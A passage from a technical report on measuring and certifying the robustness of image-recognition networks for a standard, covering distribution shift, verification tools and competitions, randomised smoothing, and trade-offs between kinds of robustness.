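Breaking results down by diagnosis, even into only three, can reveal larger losses than the average shows. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* tested a network on a public collection of children's X-rays and on X-rays from another hospital. The network's average F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.19 lower at the other hospital, and its score for viral pneumonia was 0.32 lower. That hospital used a stricter procedure to establish the diagnosis, so part of the loss may come from the labels.

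Evidence on newer models is mixed too. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison using 14 corruptions and seven benchmarks in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly related.

### Do gains on artificial corruptions carry over?

Artificial corruptions are cheap, so a standard would benefit if they could stand in for real shifts. Taori and colleagues tested this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Because more accurate models tend to do better everywhere, they first removed the effect of accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, is

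ρ = accuracy after the shift − accuracy that the line predicts

By the ImageNet-V2 formula, a network that scores 80% on the old test and 71% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2.4 points. Effective robustness is zero when the new score equals the one the line predicts.

Networks with high effective robustness to corruptions had little or none on ImageNet-V2. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one explained about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNet-V2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

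These correlations concern averages over many corruptions, and a single corruption may predict real performance better when it resembles the real condition. Koh and colleagues cite research in which training with artificial blur improved performance on naturally blurred photographs. Taori and colleagues found brightness and blur more informative than other corruptions, although no single corruption predicted natural shifts consistently. A pass on artificial fog is therefore reasonable evidence about real fog if somebody has compared the two, but weak evidence about snow or a new city. To compare them, a tester could run several networks on only a few thousand images of real fog and check whether the networks rank in the same order as on artificial fog and have similar error rates.

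Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that shifted test sets for question answering also differed greatly in how well they revealed known faults in the models.

### Choosing data to represent a condition

ISO describes two ways to decide which conditions to test. In the top-down approach, which can begin before the system exists, developers divide the domain of use into parts, such as weather, lighting and road surface, and list the changes that can occur in each. In the bottom-up approach, they collect failures from real use and look for conditions they had missed.

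The test data can be pairs of images or separate sets. In a pair, the same scene appears with and without the condition, so any change in the output must come from the condition. Such pairs are usually artificial, because real scenes rarely stay the same while fog arrives. Separate sets can contain only real images, but they may differ in other ways. Comparing foggy photographs taken at dawn with clear ones taken at noon would mix the effect of fog with the effects of low light and emptier streets. Using both kinds of data would let a tester check each against the other.

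Even when developers have foreseen a rare condition, they may have too few examples of it to measure performance reliably. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most of the rare groups had only two examples in the data used to choose between versions of a network. A version could get both right by chance, and scores on these data greatly overestimated performance on the final test.

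### Conditions that nobody foresaw

No list of test conditions can be complete. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, since nobody can define the full set. Suppose a city tests a pedestrian detector in fog, low sun and rain, and wildfire smoke then drifts across the streets. The test results would not show how well the detector works in smoke. The problem in Zech and colleagues' case was even harder to anticipate, since a list of test conditions for medical images would hardly have included the network's ability to tell which hospital took the image.

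As a precaution, testers can withhold some conditions from the developer, as Li and colleagues do with distortions that models are unlikely to have encountered. Success on several unfamiliar changes gives some reason to expect success on another, but the strength of that reason depends on the number of conditions, not the number of images. The tumour data contain 455,954 patches but come from only five hospitals. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 60 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that at most 1 hospital in 20 would have an unacceptable result.

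Testing can also continue after release. ISO's draft requires developers to collect representative data regularly during operation and retest the network against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. It also recommends retesting when developers move a network to a chip that rounds numbers differently.

Labelling new data takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the fact that two networks which often disagree cannot both be accurate. For many shifts, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line as accuracy, so a hospital could estimate the line from unlabelled scans. But *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither line holds under every kind of shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods fail where the training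 data contain strong misleading associations, such as the one between hospital and pneumonia. In those cases somebody still has to check a sample of the network's answers by hand, and until then the hospital may not know that the network has become less accurate.

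## Mathematical proofs and statistical bounds of robustness

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, whereas tests with attack programs or foggy photographs can cover only a finite number. A verification tool uses the network's weights to calculate limits on the output that hold for every input in the region. If those limits rule out a wrong answer, the network has certified robustness there, and no attack restricted to that region can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

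Proofs also improve the incentives for developers who test their own networks. A weak attack program makes a network look more robust than it is, but a weak verification tool makes it look less robust, because an image doesn't count as certified if the tool cannot determine whether the network is robust on it. Developers therefore gain by using the best verification tool available, as long as it makes no mistakes.

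### Bound propagation on a small network

The simplest way to obtain such limits is bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each a brightness from 0 to 1. It has two hidden neurons, a and b, and one output:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = a − b − 0.7

The network reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.5), a is 1.1 and b is 0.1, so the score is 0.3 and the network reports a pedestrian. Now suppose that each input may change by up to 0.1. The calculation has four steps:

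1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Their sum lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and so does a.
3. Their difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so b lies between 0 and 0.3.
4. The score is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1.

The tool returns "unknown" because a lower limit of −0.1 neither proves that the network always reports the pedestrian nor shows a failure. The limit is loose because step 4 combines the lowest a, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest b, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no image has both values.

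| Budget | Calculated lower limit | True lowest score | Tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Proved |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Unknown |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Unknown |

The network can fail at a budget of 0.2, since the image (0.6, 0.3) scores −0.1. It cannot fail at 0.1, but the tool gives the same answer for both budgets.

Better tools keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. When x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, b is never more than 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Substituting this for b gives

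score ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.775

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.05. This proves that the score is always positive.

Another remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then b equals x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise b is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.2. Splitting gives exact answers, but every neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases.

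### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied case splitting to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

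Testers had checked an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a fault between the tested points. Splitting all 300 neurons into cases would produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. It lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then corrects them, and splits a neuron into cases only after correcting it five times. Each split also tightens the limits on other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest.

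They checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one. These are seven of them:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved |
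| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The first property alone took about 110 hours of computing.

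Katz and colleagues also showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test networks that helps to explain why checking networks is this hard. Each network encodes a logic puzzle with rules such as "A or B or not C", where every letter is either true (1) or false (0). A neuron that calculates max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 only if C is true and A and B are false, which is the one combination that breaks the rule. Other neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the network can report zero broken rules. A tool that could quickly decide every network would therefore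 quickly solve every such puzzle, and solving these puzzles is a classic NP-complete problem.

This concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. Four tools even solved all 100 puzzle networks, which had up to 100 letters each.

### What verification tools could prove in 2026

In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition, the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case splitting. It answered 3,164 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

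The ACAS Xu networks are no longer difficult to verify. Three tools solved all 186 verification problems for them, including the five that Reluplex had left undecided, with a time limit of less than two minutes per problem. Splitting is still essential, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that propagates bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

| Network | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
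|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
| Simplified YOLO object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still reports the same object | 66 of 72 proved |
| Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each | The label stays the same under changes of up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
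| Classifiers of indoor objects with up to 7.4 million parameters | The label stays the same when the camera moves or turns very slightly, for example by 0.01 millimetres | 93 of 100 proved, 6 violated |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters | The label stays the same when all pixels change slightly | 0 of 45 proved, 36 violated |

So Levy and Perl are out of date when they say that networks with more than a few thousand neurons are too large for formal proof. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. A very small perturbation leaves most neurons firmly positive or firmly zero, so even a huge network may need few splits. The proven properties are also modest. A camera on a moving car shakes by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre. The YOLO property requires the detector to keep reporting an object but allows extra boxes where there is no object.

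Networks that are easy to certify also tend to be less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a leading method for certified robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves that the answer cannot change. Three of the six scored as follows:

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
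|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

At 8/255, both figures are far below those of RobustBench's record holder, which keeps about 75% accuracy under attack. Weak verification explains little of this gap, since the tool ran out of time on only 1.3% of images for the network in the second row. The main cause is training the network so that a proof is possible. A manufacturer that insisted on a proof at 8/255 would be choosing a classifier that misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary images.

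### Mistakes in verification tools

Verification tools can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from Agate, an early version of a tool with a late bug in its output, but even α,β-CROWN made one.

The competition may miss some false proofs because its rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but it had also given ten wrong answers on other networks. Counterexamples for the vision transformers were probably hard to find, because the people who set the properties had already removed the images on which a standard attack succeeded. Ladner and colleagues therefore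 want tools eventually to supply proofs that other programs can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the chip that runs the network rounds after each calculation. When a score is very close to zero, the chip's result can contradict the proof. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a set of problems designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the tools' answers were wrong.

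### Proofs for steering between tested conditions

Most of these proofs concern arbitrary changes to pixels, but car makers care more about fog or darkness. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used bound propagation to check steering in conditions between those they had driven in. They simulated a car travelling at 20 miles per hour on a highway and on an urban road. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions and another in a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

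At points along the route they captured the same view in clear and in bad conditions, and described everything in between by the formula

image(s) = clear image + s × (bad image − clear image)

For each view, the tool then has to consider only one unknown number, s, between 0 and 1, instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues cut the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated how far the steering could deviate from its value in the clear image. The car had 67 centimetres of room on each side of its lane, and they calculated that a steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use this up in 1.85 seconds, a duration they chose to fit the highway drives. A network passed if its deviation, averaged over the whole route, could not exceed that angle.

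On the highway, the calculation agreed with the simulated drives in all six combinations of network and bad condition. On the urban road, it agreed in four of six. In the other two, the network trained in mixed conditions drove safely in simulated fog and at night but did not pass the calculation. The calculation allowed the fog's density to vary from one view to the next, while the simulator kept it uniform. Real fog can be patchy, so the calculation's stricter requirement is reasonable.

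On the urban road, the network trained only in clear conditions had an average deviation of 0.69 times the limit in fog at full strength, but 1.01 times the limit at 41% strength. In low sun, its average deviation was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. A check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions, even though the car left its lane in both.

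Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to larger deviations at intermediate strengths, but this does not explain them, because the car drove in the full-strength conditions, where the calculated deviation was within the limit. Averaging is a more likely cause, because a long error to the left on one bend can cancel an equal error to the right on another. Ghalan and colleagues had also tried judging each network by its worst single view, but that rejected networks that drove well. The proof therefore covers only the average deviation and does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

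The study is also limited because nobody has driven in the intermediate conditions, and a blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like thinner fog. The formula also cannot describe the simulator's rain, which changes randomly from moment to moment.

### How much certified robustness varies between training runs

A proof applies to one set of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so repeating it with a different seed produces a different network. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on the MNIST digits, changing only the seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They did the same for the task of recognising frost in photographs of Mars, with a threshold of 84%. They then used α,β-CROWN to check 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

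| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Standard deviation of accuracy | Mean certified share | Standard deviation of certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 0.057 points | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 0.057 points | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0003 | 0.198 points | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 0.198 points | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Networks with nearly identical accuracy differed greatly in how many images the tool could certify. Le and Cao compare this variation with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2 to 10 percentage points and have no confidence intervals. They conclude that some of these gains may be luck.

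The comparison is not entirely fair, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas research on certified robustness often uses training designed to make networks more robust. They also chose budgets at which the certified share falls steeply, so small differences between networks have a large effect. An image that the tool cannot decide in five minutes counts as uncertified, so some of the variation may come from how hard the networks are to verify.

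They argue that a developer should not simply pick the seed with the best result, because its advantage may not hold on new images. When they split the 100 images into halves, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for Mars. With only ten networks, these correlations are imprecise. A standard still has to require that a certificate identify the exact weights and that the developer get a new one after every retraining, even if the accuracy has not changed.

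### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs require a lot of computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proves robustness for a vote instead of for the network itself. The user makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

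Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. The result of the vote then cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula assumes the arrangement most favourable to an attacker, a flat boundary between the winning answer and all the others. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the winning side, the original image lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from that boundary. Moving the image towards the boundary moves its noisy copies by the same amount. When the image reaches the boundary, half of the copies are on each side and the vote is tied. In any other arrangement with the same p, the attacker would have to move the image at least as far to tie the vote.

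The exact value of p is unknown, so the user estimates it from a sample and puts a cautious lower limit into the formula. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 3/n rule gives p ≥ 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.7. With a million copies, R rises only to about 2.3. The certificate is therefore a mathematical bound that holds with a stated confidence, not an absolute proof.

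Smoothing works for networks of any size and does not require access to the weights, but it has three serious drawbacks for a car. First, the guarantee applies only to the vote, so a system that makes ten decisions a second, with 10,000 noisy copies for each, would have to run the network 100,000 times a second. Second, σ = 0.5 is half of the full brightness range, and noise that strong hides detail from the network. Third, a radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over a colour image of 2 million pixels, it allows each value to change by about a fifteenth of one brightness step, although an attacker could also concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

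### Estimating small probabilities of failure

A network cannot be proved robust if even one perturbation makes it fail, however unlikely that perturbation is to occur by chance. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates how likely a random perturbation is to cause a failure. Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, so the method samples in stages that move progressively closer to failure.

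Suppose a tester draws 1,000 random perturbations and keeps the 100 that bring the network closest to a wrong answer. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 to produce 1,000 new perturbations that are at least as close, and again keeps the closest 100. Each stage keeps one in ten, so if the perturbations kept at the sixth stage are the first to cause errors, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Plain sampling would need about a million perturbations to find one failure.

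The result is an estimate without the certainty of a proof. If the dangerous perturbations form a small, isolated group, the early stages may discard everything near them, which would make the estimate far too low. The estimate also depends on which perturbations the tester treats as likely.

RoMA, the tool in Levy and Perl's proposal for regulators, randomly perturbs an image many times and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each version. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to do so, RoMA calculates how often the confidence would exceed a danger threshold. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one category and adds a margin for sampling error.

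Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates on small ACAS Xu networks were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. This accuracy is useful for moderate failure rates but of little use for checking a target of one in a billion, because an error of a hundredth of a percentage point is 100,000 times larger than the target. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the values are sometimes far from normally distributed, in which case the guarantee fails, and that sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors.

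gRoMA examines only images that the network already classifies correctly. It leaves out pedestrians whom the detector misses in the original photograph, so a braking system could receive a good certificate and still miss many people. A regulator would have to add these errors separately.

A low failure probability also does not protect against attackers, as the linear classifier described earlier showed, and Levy and Perl do not claim otherwise.

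### Is proof the best basis for a standard?

A proof is better evidence than a test when engineers can write down the property they want to check. The ACAS Xu networks are well suited to proofs because their inputs are physical quantities. For example, engineers can express "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as limits on an angle and a distance, and a proof then covers every encounter within those limits.

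Even there, writing the right property was hard. The 35 networks that violated the second property in the table were behaving acceptably. They tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The property was wrong, and a standard that required it would have rejected usable networks.

The difficulty is much greater for a camera, because nobody has written "is a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values. Engineers instead prove that the network's answer stays the same for images close to a photograph that a person has labelled. Such a proof covers only a tiny region around each photograph. A developer who certifies the detector on 3,000 photographs of pedestrians has still only sampled the pedestrians that the car will meet, so the 3/n rule still applies to the next one. The guarantee can even be harmful if the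 region is too large, as with the certified digit classifier that kept its original labels after the digits had changed.

Engineers can also describe natural changes with a second program. One set of networks in VNN-COMP joins a digit classifier to a network that generates slanted versions of each digit, and several tools answered all 72 questions about it. The proofs cover only the generator's output, which may differ from real handwriting. Ghalan and colleagues found a similar problem with a standard physical formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well. The steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so a proof based on the formula would have been mathematically correct but misleading about how the network behaves in the simulator.

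Proofs are a good basis for one part of a standard. A regulator could require them where the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. For cameras, it could accept them as evidence about small changes to the image, alongside tests on real photographs of fog and snow. ISO/IEC 24029-2 already covers the use of such formal methods. To rely on a proof, the regulator would need to know the network's exact weights, the property proved, the tool used and the kind of arithmetic the car's chip uses. It would also need a second tool to check the result.

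## Why one robustness score cannot serve every use

Attack programs, foggy photographs and proofs each produce their own figures, so a buyer may have to compare a dozen numbers for every network. A standard could spare buyers this work by combining the numbers into one score. The argument against using the same score for every purpose has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The kinds of robustness are partly independent of each other, and some conflict.
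2. Anyone who combines them into one score must therefore decide how much each one counts.
3. How much each one should count depends on the use.
4. So a single score will put the wrong system first for some uses.

Robustness tests should be weighted differently for different uses, because each use faces different threats. A sorting machine in a locked factory needs little protection from attackers, but a camera at a border gate needs a lot. The case against a single score also depends on the empirical claim that no system does better than its rivals on every test, since such a system would rank first whatever the weights.

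### Training that helps with noise and hurts in fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained the same network design in different ways and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the small CIFAR-10 photographs. AutoAugment, in the last column, is a mixture of image transformations that an algorithm selected to raise ordinary accuracy.

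| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Frosted glass | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Low contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

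Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise by 15 points and lowered it in fog by 17. Yin and colleagues explain this by separating an image into coarse patterns, such as broad areas of light and dark, and fine ones, such as grain. Noise mostly changes the fine patterns, while fog and low contrast mostly change the coarse ones. Training with noise or adversarial attacks makes a network rely on coarse patterns, so it loses more accuracy when those change. When the researchers added noise only to the coarsest patterns, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained with noise or attacks, but it did much worse than they did when the noise was in the finest patterns.

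The explanation is incomplete. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as fog, which should have prepared it for fog. But its accuracy in the densest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

AutoAugment shows that better training can ease the conflict, since it beat ordinary training on all but one corruption.

In the last two rows of the table, adversarial training is better than ordinary training by average accuracy but worse by mean corruption error, although both figures come from the same 15 results and count every corruption once. The two measures differ because mean corruption error averages the ratios of a network's error rates to those of a reference network, here the ordinary one. On brightened images, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6. Under shot noise, it lowered the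 error rate from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.5. The loss of 8 points therefore counts for more than the gain of 15, even though nobody chose to weight it more heavily.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The adversarially trained network was also 9 points less accurate on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in a simple invented task. A classifier must label each example + or −. It is given one strong clue, which is either +1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time, and thousands of weak clues, each barely better than a coin toss. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a random spread of 1. Their average has a spread of only 0.01, so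 its sign is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 towards the wrong class can reverse that average while hardly changing the strong clue.

The strong clue can indicate + while the weak clues indicate −. This happens with the 5% of − examples whose strong clue is misleading, and when an attacker alters the weak clues in any of the 95% of + examples whose strong clue is right. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart. If it follows the weak clues, it gets the 5% right and the 95% wrong, so each percentage point of ordinary accuracy gained this way lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% at most 76%. A classifier that relies on the strong clue alone has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

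Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real photographs are unlike this task, in which examples of the two classes can be almost identical. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one colour value, while an attacker is usually allowed to change each value by at most 8. They prove that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. It gives each image the label of the class with the nearest possible example, so an attacker would have to move an image at least half the distance between the classes to change its label. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

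The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one, since nobody has every possible picture of a cat. The classifier would also keep the original label on the altered images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged unrecognisable.

In practice, the loss of accuracy has shrunk but has not disappeared. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget to 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Hardly any robust network was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, and none by more than half a point. On ImageNet, the robust networks published in 2019 were on average 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of the time. For those published in 2024, the average gap was 14 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*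 (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

Small changes in training do not always produce a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a larger share of unaltered training images made a large network 0.4 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points less robust at a perturbation size of 8/255. The same change made a smaller network slightly better on both measures. A company that buys a robust network today still has to expect some loss of accuracy, whether or not the trade-off is unavoidable in theory.

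### Conflicts between kinds of attack

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used the same invented task to prove that resistance to one attack can rule out resistance to another. An attacker who may make one large change can reverse the strong clue but not thousands of weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists tiny changes to every clue but fails against a single large change, while one that relies on the weak clues does the opposite. No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, the same as always giving one answer.

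The conflict was milder in experiments on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and it was 71% accurate against them. They also tested it against an attack that limits the sum of all changes to the image (the ℓ1 norm), so it can alter a few values a lot. The network's accuracy averaged 44.9% across the two attacks, but fell to 16.4% when the attacker could use whichever worked on each image. Training against both attacks raised this worst-case accuracy to 61.1%. A network trained only against the ℓ1 attack reached 66.2% against it, so without any conflict a single network could have reached 66.2% against both.

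Later studies agree that robustness to one kind of attack is a poor guide to robustness to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench under several norms. Their average robustness across these norms was 12.3 points lower than their robustness under ℓ∞, and their robustness under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) further trained a network that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks against each of a range of attacks, and measured how its resistance to the others changed. The gains and losses added up to a small net loss.

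As counterevidence, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) presents a method that sends each image to one of several specialised parts of a network. It beat two earlier methods on ordinary accuracy and on all three norms at once, but only 18.2% of CIFAR-100 images withstood all three kinds of attack.

### Do the kinds of robustness improve together?

Experiments that change only one network's training may exaggerate how much different kinds of robustness conflict across finished products, which differ in many other ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy and three kinds of robustness. Robustness to attacks had no statistically significant correlation with robustness to corruptions or to unfamiliar styles such as sketches.

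Training can improve one kind of robustness while harming another. One training recipe raised the share of a network's accuracy that survived attack from 12% to 47%, but cut the share that survived corruption from 50% to 6%. The 47% may be too high because the main tests used two simple gradient-based attacks, though Hesse and colleagues report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack.

Other results from Hesse and colleagues weaken premise 1. Most of the nine qualities improved together, and more accurate networks tended to be more robust to attacks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) had found the reverse among 18 ImageNet networks. The newer result is compatible with adversarial training lowering accuracy, because the better designs and additional data behind newer networks can raise both accuracy and robustness. When Hesse and colleagues compared 11 networks with adversarially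 trained versions, accuracy fell from 82% to 74%.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that larger networks were harder to fool on average across six kinds of change, from random noise to new styles. Adversarial training, by contrast, helped with changes of structure but not of colour.

Premise 1 therefore holds in a moderate form. A modern network can beat an old one on every test, and then a single score does no harm. But when competing products are similar in age and size, their developers have often gained one kind of robustness by giving up some of another.

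### Three systems and three buyers

Suppose three systems have the following accuracies, all invented:

| System | Sensor noise | New site | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 84 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| C | 88 | 90 | 5 |

A border agency expects noise, new sites and attacks, and weights all three equally. A group of hospitals keeps its computers isolated, so it ignores attacks and weights noise and new sites equally. A factory has a noisy camera and only occasionally opens a new production line, so it gives noise a weight of 0.9, new production lines 0.1 and attacks 0.

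| Buyer | A | B | C | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border agency | 62.0 | 71.7 | 61.0 | B |
| Hospitals | 88.0 | 77.5 | 89.0 | C |
| Factory | 91.2 | 79.5 | 88.2 | A |

If a standard published only the equally weighted score, the hospitals would buy B, which makes more than twice as many errors as C in their conditions.

Even equal weights favour the test whose scores vary most. The attack scores range from 5 to 60 and the noise scores only from 80 to 92, so attacks largely decide the result. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem in their combined score, QUBA, by measuring how many standard deviations a network lies above or below the average for each quality. If the agency applied that method to these three systems, still with equal weights, A would score 0.21, C 0.20 and B −0.41, moving B from first place to last.

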